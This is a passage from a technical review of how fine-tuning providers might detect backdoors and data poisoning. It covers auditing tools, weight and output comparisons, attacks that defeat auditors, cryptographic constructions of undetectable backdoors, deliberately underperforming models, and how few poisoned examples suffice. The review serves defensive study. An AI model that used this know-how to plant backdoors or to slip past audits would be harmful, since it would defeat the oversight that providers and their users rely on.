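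Another approach is to make the tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a tuned model report its behaviour, using several hundred tuned versions of one model whose behaviours were already known. The provider can attach the add-on to any new model tuned from the same original. On nine models made with the disguised training of Halawi and colleagues, a summary of the reports named the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The add-on was trained without any disguised text. It revealed that the models would comply with harmful requests, but not how the requests were disguised.

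That 57.8% shouldn't be compared with Egler's 56.2%, because it comes without a false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues say that the rate is high and that the add-on tends to falsely report behaviours from its training. When they tried it on two models trained to underperform deliberately on certain tests, it reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't do it. A provider could use such reports to choose further questions, but not to decide whether a job is malicious.

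Human experts have struggled with the same task. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing team that had to tell two deliberately underperforming models from three innocent ones and classified only one of the five correctly.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A provider can also look for what training changed. Kocher and colleagues do this with the models' outputs alone. At each position in a body of ordinary text, both models give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score. The method subtracts the original model's score from the tuned model's:

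difference = score after training − score before training.

It then counts which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. A model tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else, so the list can reveal the training subject without anyone asking about it. On models with many planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of them in one pass.

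The provider can compare the weights and internal activity too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests all three approaches on backdoored versions of one small model. Each method turned its comparison into a ranked list of tokens, and the researchers measured how high a token naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The best method, which compares weights, put such a token in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in the list and realise that it mattered, so the method wouldn't necessarily detect 11 of 12 backdoors in practice.

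They also trained innocent models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that seemed to find the trigger ranked it just as high in an innocent model, so it had detected text the model learned to recognise, which isn't necessarily a backdoor. Any comparison with the original model has this problem, since every fine-tuning job is meant to change the model.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for tasks that an attacker has poisoned. In three rounds of testing on 48 clean models, it wrongly flagged one model in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. Three of these four false alarms came from the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to a certain task. The method couldn't tell this habit from planted bias without knowing which tasks the model had trained on. The provider of a fine-tuning API could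 check this in the training file.

Some papers on comparison methods claim nearly perfect results. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares models' internal activity after filtering out changes of style. It reports perfect separation of clean and contaminated models when only 1% of the training data is harmful, but those scores come from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters. The test across four model families used 5% harmful data, and one family scored below 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The abstract, however, claims perfect separation across all four families at 1%. All the harmful data was bad medical advice. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single-author preprint and provide little evidence about large commercial models.

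Separating dangerous models from safe ones doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested detectors on models at intervals during training, without readjusting the detectors for the new runs. One detector ranked dangerous versions above safe ones almost perfectly in both Mistral and Qwen, two families of open-weight models. Yet with its threshold fixed in advance, it flagged all 45 safe versions of Mistral and missed all 8 dangerous versions of Qwen. Two other detectors raised far fewer false alarms but still missed half of the dangerous Qwen versions. A provider would have to recheck its thresholds for each base model, and probably whenever customers submitted new kinds of data.

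Backdoor scanners have some of the best results on both missed backdoors and false alarms. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20%. A backdoor that removes refusals has no fixed output, so it may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a tool that could help a reviewer with such cases. On one test model, the tool's top-ranked prompts were close in meaning to the trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. A reviewer could look for the trigger by trying variations of those prompts.

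### When the attacker knows about the auditor

Several of these methods fail against an attacker who knows how they work, but the attacks often require powers that a fine-tuning customer lacks. Merrill and Medley (2026), in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, cut the detection rate of Shenoy's add-on from 100% to between 0% and 20% on seven models by altering the weights without noticeably changing the models' behaviour. A customer who never holds the weights can't do this. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single comparison method withstood both of the evasions they tried. Those evasions also require control over how training runs or over the finished weights. The provider normally keeps that control, so auditing should be easier on a closed service than on models that strangers upload for public download.

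Auditors look most vulnerable when they rely on the training data, because the customer controls it. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that AI auditors reading the training data reliably flagged several older attacks but almost never flagged a newer one. Those auditors saw only the data, so they could not question the tuned model or compare it with the original. Egler's agent can do both and might have done better, but its strongest results also depended on finding clues in the data about what to test. Without such clues, it would have only generic tests and questions, which did poorly on their own. The provider would then have to compare the models' weights or internal activity, which the attacker controls less, but there is still little evidence on how often those comparisons raise false alarms.

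## What has been proved about backdoors that no one can detect?

Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every auditor, including those that nobody has built yet. The proofs depend on certain calculations being as hard as experts believe. Most also assume that the attacker can do things a fine-tuning customer normally can't, such as choose the model's weights.

### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

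In everyday use, a backdoor is undetectable if the available tools fail to find it. The cryptographic definition covers every efficient test. It compares two ways of making a model, an honest training procedure and the attacker's altered version. A test receives a model without knowing which procedure produced it, and either flags it or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

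|P(test flags an altered model) − P(test flags an honest model)| is negligible.

The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. If the two are almost equal, the test is barely better than flagging models at random, like a pointwise check on an attack in which every item looks ordinary. For comparison, Egler's auditing agent had a gap of about 55 percentage points between the two rates on the attacks in its study.

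"Efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a number n, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A gap is negligible if, for every k, it stays below 1/n^k once n is large enough. An attacker can therefore use a little more computation to lengthen the key, and detection soon takes more computation than any defender could realistically do.

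The proofs have to assume that some problem is intractable, because a test with unlimited time could often find the backdoor by trying every possible key. They show that any efficient test for the backdoor would also solve that problem. Experts believe the problems used in these proofs are intractable, and much of computer security already depends on this, but nobody has proved it.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it just by querying the model. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to all the weights, which the provider of a fine-tuning API has.

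### A backdoor that works like a signature check

The first construction uses digital signatures, which let people prove that a message came from them. The signer creates a secret key and a public key, then uses the secret key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits one particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits but can't produce one, even after seeing many signed messages.

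*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The dishonest firm builds in a signature check, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it answers normally. The firm can then sell approvals by telling applicants which small details to change.

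To find this backdoor by testing, the bank would have to produce a valid signature. Suppose one string in 2^256 is valid. If the bank tried a trillion strings a second for the age of the universe, it would test about 2^98 of them, with about a 1 in 2^158 chance of success. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because any efficient way to find an input on which the two models differ would also be a way to forge signatures.

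The theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, so a defender who can only query the model would find the result hard to dispute.

The signature-based backdoor is much less of a problem for a defender who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so an inspector who recognised it could reject the model without triggering the backdoor. An inspector without the secret key still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

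Further training might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who controls a network's design can rewrite the network, keeping it about the same size, so that ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. They also show that adding random noise to inputs can disable some backdoors even if no one has found them, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

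### Backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights

The same paper gives a white-box result for a much narrower family of models, those trained with a method called random Fourier features. This method uses a network with one hidden layer, picks that layer's weights at random, and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs the method faithfully on the data the customer specified and tampers only with the random numbers.

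The altered numbers contain a pattern along one secret direction. They are roughly like a cloud of points in a thousand dimensions that looks like random scatter from almost every angle, but from one angle falls into thin, evenly spaced layers. Anyone who knows the angle can see the layers at once, but the known ways of finding them without it take far too long. Adding the secret direction to an input also triggers the backdoor, which reverses the model's answer.

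Here the assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding very short steps between grid points appears to be hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards depend on that difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for their backdoor could be used to solve such a problem. They give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables.

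These networks have little in common with a large language model, which has many layers and learns nearly all of its weights. The lattice backdoor also has a practical flaw, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the key.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers far more kinds of model by adding a step called obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

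In outline, the proof compares three programs. The first is the honest model. The second adds a hidden branch that runs only if the input includes a seed that generates a certain stored number. The stored number is chosen at random, and almost certainly no seed generates it, because seeds have λ bits and stored numbers have 2λ bits, so at most one number in 2^λ has a seed. Without a seed, the branch never runs, so the second program behaves exactly like the first, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. In the third program, the attacker generates the stored number from a secret seed, so the branch works. No efficient test can tell a number generated this way from a random one, so the third program is also indistinguishable from the first.

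This argument works for any training method, but only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. Otherwise, the obfuscation reveals the attacker. Honest developers might obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets or private training data, but known methods are far too slow for models of useful size.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues describe a backdoor that switches the model to a second, malicious one when a prompt contains a hidden code. They assume that such a code can be hidden in text without changing the text's apparent meaning, but they don't build a method for doing so. The result is therefore more conditional than the one for other networks.

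Other work on language models proves a weaker result. Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor in 2024 that no efficient attacker or auditor can trigger without the secret, even if they can see the weights, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). But the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still notice that something was there.

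### A backdoor that escapes even unlimited computation

Someone with unlimited computing power could detect all of these backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) shows how to plant backdoors that even this person could not detect, in a family of networks that can have many layers. The attacker again controls only random numbers, this time in the first layer, and otherwise follows the honest training algorithm.

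The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a fixed random matrix to get a smaller set of m numbers. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values in an image.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and altered models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any test can achieve, however long it runs. If the first layer reduces n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, the formula gives 0.1, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch at most about 11% of the altered models.

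Unlimited computation doesn't help a test detect the backdoor, because a search for the attacker's key would find similar keys in honest models too. In this construction, the key is a pattern that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged, and every network in the family has such patterns. The altered model differs from an honest one mainly in that its maker already knows one of them. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find one that works nearly as well.

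The result is stronger than the earlier ones because it covers every test, but the gap of √(m/n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Small differences could add up if a defender examined many altered models from the same source. The backdoor is also an unusual one. It lets its owner make two very different inputs look alike to the model, which could fool systems such as image recognition, but it doesn't make a language model answer harmful requests.

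Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody could detect the backdoor, but they didn't prove that its owner gained much from it.

### Two claims about realistic image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to apply these ideas to networks that people use. Both test only image classifiers and assume the attacker can edit the weights of a trained model.

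Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, describe an attack that hides a faint signal in a model's weights and covers it with random noise. They claim to prove that telling the altered model from a noisy copy of the original is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance, but the altered models lost up to about 8 points of accuracy.

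The proof matters in practice only if the noisy copy should count as an honest model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise doesn't change the model's answers, so a fair detector has to accept the noisy copy and therefore can't reject the backdoored model either. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a copy. Their objection is serious if the defender has the original model, because a provider that never adds such noise could reject any noisy model without rejecting an honest one.

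Eggen and colleagues present their own attack more cautiously. They strengthen a direction that the model already uses to separate two kinds of image, which leaves less foreign structure to find. To detect the change, an auditor would have to distinguish two unknown distributions of weights, which they conjecture is intractable. They tested five existing defences on two kinds of network, and none removed the backdoor without ruining the model. Those tests don't establish that no efficient way to detect the backdoor exists.

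### When a defender can recognise the trigger

The results so far concern whether a defender can tell that a model has a backdoor. A provider that monitors live traffic must instead decide whether a particular input is triggering one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that this is sometimes possible. They model the task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

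1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an honest function f from some class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which case it is.

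A class is defendable if some strategy wins this game with high probability against every attacker. The attacker knows the strategy, so this guarantee holds against adaptive attackers. None of the experiments on auditing agents could give such a guarantee.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose the honest function, f, before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger before choosing either function could make the honest function return 1 on the trigger and the altered function return 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns 1 on a random input, together with another random input, and could only guess whether the function had been altered.

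**With unlimited computation**, the answer depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination. For example, functions that output 1 inside one interval on a line and 0 outside it can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, so their VC dimension is 2.

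If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d, which mathematicians write as ε = o(1/d).

To see why the defender can't do better, suppose the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and each of these inputs is equally likely. The attacker picks a random labelling as f and flips only the trigger's label to get f*. The new labelling is as random as the old one, so the defender learns nothing from it. This attack changes the labels of 1/d of the inputs, so the defender has a chance only if the attacker is limited to changing a smaller share.

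If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can win by learning. The defender samples about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's outputs, and uses them to predict its output on the suspect input. Since f and f* rarely differ, the sample probably contains no input where they do, in which case the prediction shows what f would output. If the actual output is different, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

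A defender using this strategy loses at most about 15dε of the time, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. With d = 10, that limit is 0.15% if the backdoor affects one input in 100,000 and 15% if it affects one in 1,000. Rare triggers are easier to catch in this game, unlike in release tests, because the defender is given the trigger and a rarer one forces the attacker to choose a stranger function.

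The VC dimension also determines how much data is needed to learn a function from a class, so with unlimited computation, defending is as hard as learning. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows with its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights, the guarantee might cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions.

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time, so no real defender could use it on large problems. But if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, the defender can use that learning method instead, so the class is efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable even though they can't be learned efficiently. For example, no efficient method can learn a completely random function from examples. But in a collection of such functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an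 altered function that rarely differs from the original, and the defender wins automatically.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function. They conjecture that this also holds for ordinary programs, but they haven't found a natural example of such a class.

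A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, with an answer at the end of each path. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a backdoor by counting the questions on the suspect input's path, which takes no more time than running the tree once. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2^40, or about a trillion. For the backdoor to affect so few inputs, the trigger's paths through the honest and altered trees must contain at least 40 questions in total. But a random input has probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, of following a path of 20 or more questions in the honest tree. The trigger's path through the altered tree therefore almost always has more than 20, and the defender can flag any input with such a long path.

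Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output instead of learning what the output should have been. Activation probes on a language model are meant to do something similar, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for them.

Circuits are networks of simple logical operations, and those of reasonable size can represent any efficient computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a backdoor can be hidden in these circuits so that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing, even if it affects only a single input.

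The attacker uses an obfuscated function whose answers look random. To plant the backdoor, they replace it with a version that stores one wrong answer, for the trigger input. The rest of the program works with a modified key that contains no usable information about the correct answer for that input, so a defender can read the entire program and still not know whether the stored answer is right. A defender with unlimited computing time would win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

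Whether a defender can find the trigger also depends on what they know about how the function was made. A defender with the original key could find it immediately. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, although trained networks can be hard to interpret for other reasons. They also suggest that a defender who can see the whole training process may have enough information to find the trigger anyway.

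Another limit of the positive results is that they protect only against an attack method that must work for a random trigger. A malicious customer can choose their own trigger, so the theorems don't guarantee that a monitor will recognise one picked because it is hard to recognise.

### Who controls what

The attacker's powers differ a great deal between these results, as do the assumptions behind them.

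| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | The whole model, including its design and weights | Answers to queries | Proved for any model, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Only the randomness in the hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Proved for networks with one hidden layer, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
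| Kalavasis and colleagues, neural networks | The whole training process and the weights | All weights | Proved if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist and honest models are obfuscated too |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | The whole training process and the weights | All weights | As above, and also assumes a way to hide codes in text |
| Christiano and colleagues, possible defence | The function, but not the trigger | The whole function and the suspect input | Proved; one extension to ordinary programs is a conjecture |
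| Christiano and colleagues, impossible defence | The function, but not the trigger | The whole function and the suspect input | Proved for circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Only the randomness in the first layer | All weights | Proved for a restricted family; lattice assumptions are needed only to show that others can't find a key |
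| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a trained image classifier | All weights | Proved only in comparison with a noisy copy, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | The weights of a trained image classifier | All weights | Conjectured |

None of these results covers an attacker who controls only the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such an attacker would probably fail to plant an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can find traces that poisoned examples leave in a model.

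## Do those proofs apply to a customer who supplies only data?

The proofs don't apply directly, because their attackers control a model's weights, the randomness of its training or the function it computes, whereas a fine-tuning customer controls only a dataset. A preprint from October 2026 argues that this difference favours the defender, because if an attacker plants a secret rule purely through labelled examples, a defender can learn the same rule from no more examples than the attacker used. But the defender must already have examples it knows are triggers, and getting those may be the hardest part.

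### What control over data allows

On a fine-tuning API, the provider does the training, so a customer can change the weights only by uploading examples. Choudhary and colleagues call this influence indirect and point out that it can leave recognisable traces in the model's internal activity. A provider that draws its own random numbers also prevents the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

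Indirect influence can still be strong. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies when an attacker who adds data can make training end at weights of their choice. No amount of poisoned data is enough for some targets, but even a tiny amount can work for least-squares regression, a basic method of fitting a line to data. The paper counts a target as reachable if suitable data exists, however hard that data would be to find.

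If a customer could steer a language model to exact weights in this way, they might be able to plant the cryptographic backdoors. That looks infeasible, since the customer would have to control billions of weights without seeing any of them, but nobody has proved that it is.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers. The attacker pairs prompts that satisfy the rule with a malicious answer and other prompts with normal answers. For the backdoor to be useful, the trained model must misbehave on new prompts that satisfy the rule. A model that does this has learned the rule from examples, so anyone with similar examples could run the same training and get the same result.

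The formal version calls the rule a verifier, V. It gives V(x) = 1 if prompt x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. A second function, B(M, x), equals 1 if model M shows the malicious behaviour on x, and someone must be able to compute it quickly. The attacker has installed the rule in M, with error rates ε₁ and ε₀, if

P(B(M, x) = 0 | V(x) = 1) ≤ ε₁ and P(B(M, x) = 1 | V(x) = 0) ≤ ε₀,

where x comes from some fixed distribution of prompts, D. The second condition is necessary because a model that misbehaved on every prompt would satisfy the first without having learned any rule.

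Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of a sample S. S contains m prompts x drawn independently from D, each labelled with V(x). Everything else in training, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, must be independent of V.

The central result, Lemma 1, defines a classifier

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

In words, train a model on S, give it the prompt x, and check whether it misbehaves. This procedure takes labelled examples of V and returns a way to predict V on new prompts, so it is a learning algorithm for V. It is efficient because both the training and the check are. It misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly flags at most a share ε₀ of other prompts, so

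P(h_S(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ P(V(x) = 0).

If a backdoor fails on 10% of triggers and fires on 1% of other prompts, and half the prompts are triggers, the classifier is wrong at most 5.5% of the time. An attacker who wants to pass release tests needs a small ε₀, and by the lemma, the defender gets the same small error rate.

Corollary 1 uses the lemma to rule out what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry, in which an attacker can install a backdoor V efficiently but every efficient defender with a reasonable number of labelled examples has only a negligible chance of approximating V. If such a backdoor existed and the attacker used m examples to install it, a defender with m labelled examples of its own could run the attacker's training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public. Whenever the installation succeeded, the defender would have a good approximation of V by Lemma 1, which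 contradicts the supposed asymmetry.

If an efficient algorithm can learn V, the defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, poisoning can't install it, because a training run that installed it would itself be such an algorithm. In the cryptographic constructions, a hard problem keeps the defender from finding the backdoor, but here the same kind of hardness would stop the model from learning it.

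Hiding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key appears in the prompt, a provider that logs prompts can read it. If the key doesn't appear there, it can reach the weights only through the labels, and the lemma applies. The argument covers only backdoors that run entirely inside the model, so it excludes a system that relies on an outside server to check a signature.

### How the argument held up in experiments

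Kaneko tested the argument on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The malicious behaviour was a fixed phrase, and the possible triggers were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Only the attacker knew the position or the weights.

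The attacker's score was how accurately the backdoored model misbehaved on new triggers and behaved normally on other lists. The defender trained another copy of the original model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. Half of all lists were triggers, so guessing would score 0.50. The averages over the four models were as follows.

| Triggers in training | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
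|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the largest sample, the attacker scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the easy rule, depending on the model, and the defender scored between 0.85 and 0.93. On the hard rule, both stayed within 0.02 of chance. Both rules relied on a secret, so secrecy alone didn't make a rule hard to reconstruct.

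Even with the hard rule, the backdoored models distinguished trigger lists from other lists in the training data with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, so they had memorised most of the triggers without learning the rule. A real attacker might be satisfied with using memorised triggers as passwords. On a fine-tuning API, however, those passwords would all be in the uploaded file, and the provider could test the finished model on every prompt in the file.

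The hard rule is also much smaller than any used for encryption. It is hard here because ordinary training methods are known to fail on rules of this form, and a specialised solver might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what fine-tuning can learn, but it doesn't test the cryptographic assumption.

In another experiment, triggers had to contain between one and ten particular strings. As the number of strings grew, the attacker and the defender both needed more examples to get below 5% error. On a scale where each step is roughly a threefold increase, the median number the attacker needed was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. Kaneko also tried three published types of backdoor and got similar results.

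| Type of trigger | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These backdoors were designed to be hard for particular detectors to spot, but that didn't make them harder for a defender to learn to recognise from labelled examples.

### Where the theorem falls short of a real service

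Kaneko assumes that the training prompts are a random sample from the distribution used to evaluate the backdoor. The attacker may choose that distribution, even knowing the rule, but unlike a real customer, can't pick individual prompts to teach the rule. Suppose a rule depends on whether an even number of certain secret switches are on. Ordinary training gets almost no signal from random settings of all the switches, but someone who knew the rule could choose examples that reveal which switches matter, one at a time. A rule too hard to learn from random examples might therefore be learnable from chosen ones, and the theorem doesn't show that such a rule can't be installed.

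Kaneko explicitly excludes training prompts optimised against a secret and says no known poisoning attack has used such prompts to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Chosen examples would probably help a provider as much as they help the model, because the provider has the same file, but this is an inference and not part of the theorem.

The theorem also assumes the defender has a labelled sample with representative triggers. Kaneko suggests that these could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, and accepts that an attacker can make them hard to find. To see what happens without them, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model misbehaved. With one or two required strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight it needed about one step more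 data, and with ten it usually failed. Even this test gave the defender a large advantage, because the search method looked for inputs that produced the malicious phrase, and a provider usually doesn't know what the malicious output will be.

The check B is a problem for the same reason. In the experiments, it only had to look for an exact phrase. A classifier could serve as B if the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, but if the backdoor makes it give slightly biased advice, there may be no reliable check, and the lemma can't be applied without one.

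Rare triggers also weaken the formal result. Asymmetry is defined by the defender's overall accuracy, so if one prompt in 1,000 is a trigger, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate and counts as a successful reconstruction. The lemma is more useful here because it separates the error rate on triggers from the error rate on other prompts.

A more basic limit is that the result is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, and Kaneko says it doesn't cover detecting or removing the backdoor. A defender with labelled triggers already knows the backdoor exists. The paper therefore doesn't rule out an undetected backdoor planted through data alone.

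Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any poisoning attack that achieves its effect is also detectable, provided the defender is watching a source of data that was once clean. This could help when a long-standing customer's contractor starts adding bad samples, but a malicious customer with a new account has no clean history for comparison.

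Kaneko's paper is a recent single-author preprint, so few specialists have had time to check it. The core of the proof is short and easy to follow, and the doubts are mostly about how well its assumptions match a real service. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents new experiments as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. The method compares a tuned model's weights with those of the original model and several innocent tuned models, then identifies the token that the changes affect most unusually. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, that token was part of the trigger.

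This is encouraging for providers because the two attackers who defeated the method had powers that a customer lacks. One controlled which layers training changed and filled the other layers with misleading values, and the other added a term to the training objective. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and only six innocent models were tested. The method flagged none of them, but six is too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 39%. Khilar also recovered only part of a trigger phrase, which is much easier than reconstructing a complex rule. The experiments show that some backdoors planted through data leave readable traces, but not that all such backdoors must.

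### How few examples are enough

The lemma links the number of examples an attacker needs to the number a defender needs, and several recent papers have measured how many an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 planted a simple backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

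Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In an 8-billion-parameter model, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's service. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuning backdoors, reports that tens of poisoned examples have often been enough to create a simple backdoor.

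More complicated behaviour takes more data. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) needed at least several hundred examples to plant a hidden action in a small AI agent, and the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used fewer than 1,000 examples to plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but a flexible loyalty to a particular politician took far longer to train.

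*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. After further clean training, a 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the hidden command at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string, compared with 92.7% when the trigger was more ordinary. The amount of data needed therefore varies greatly with the behaviour, the trigger and the later training.

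A malicious customer writes the whole file and can include as many poisoned examples as they like. Using only a few helps this customer mainly because they are harder to find. If 250 poisoned examples sit in a file of 100,000, a reviewer has to read about 1,200 examples at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. A contractor who can slip only a few samples into an honest company's data may be able to carry out the attack only if a few are enough.

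If 250 examples are enough to teach the rule to a model, the lemma implies that a defender could, at least in theory, reconstruct the rule from 250 labelled examples drawn the same way. The comparison assumes that training gives consistent results, which isn't always true near the minimum. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, four runs that differed only in their random numbers ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A provider that reran a suspicious training job to investigate it might therefore get a model without a working backdoor.

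### What a provider can do with the customer's dataset

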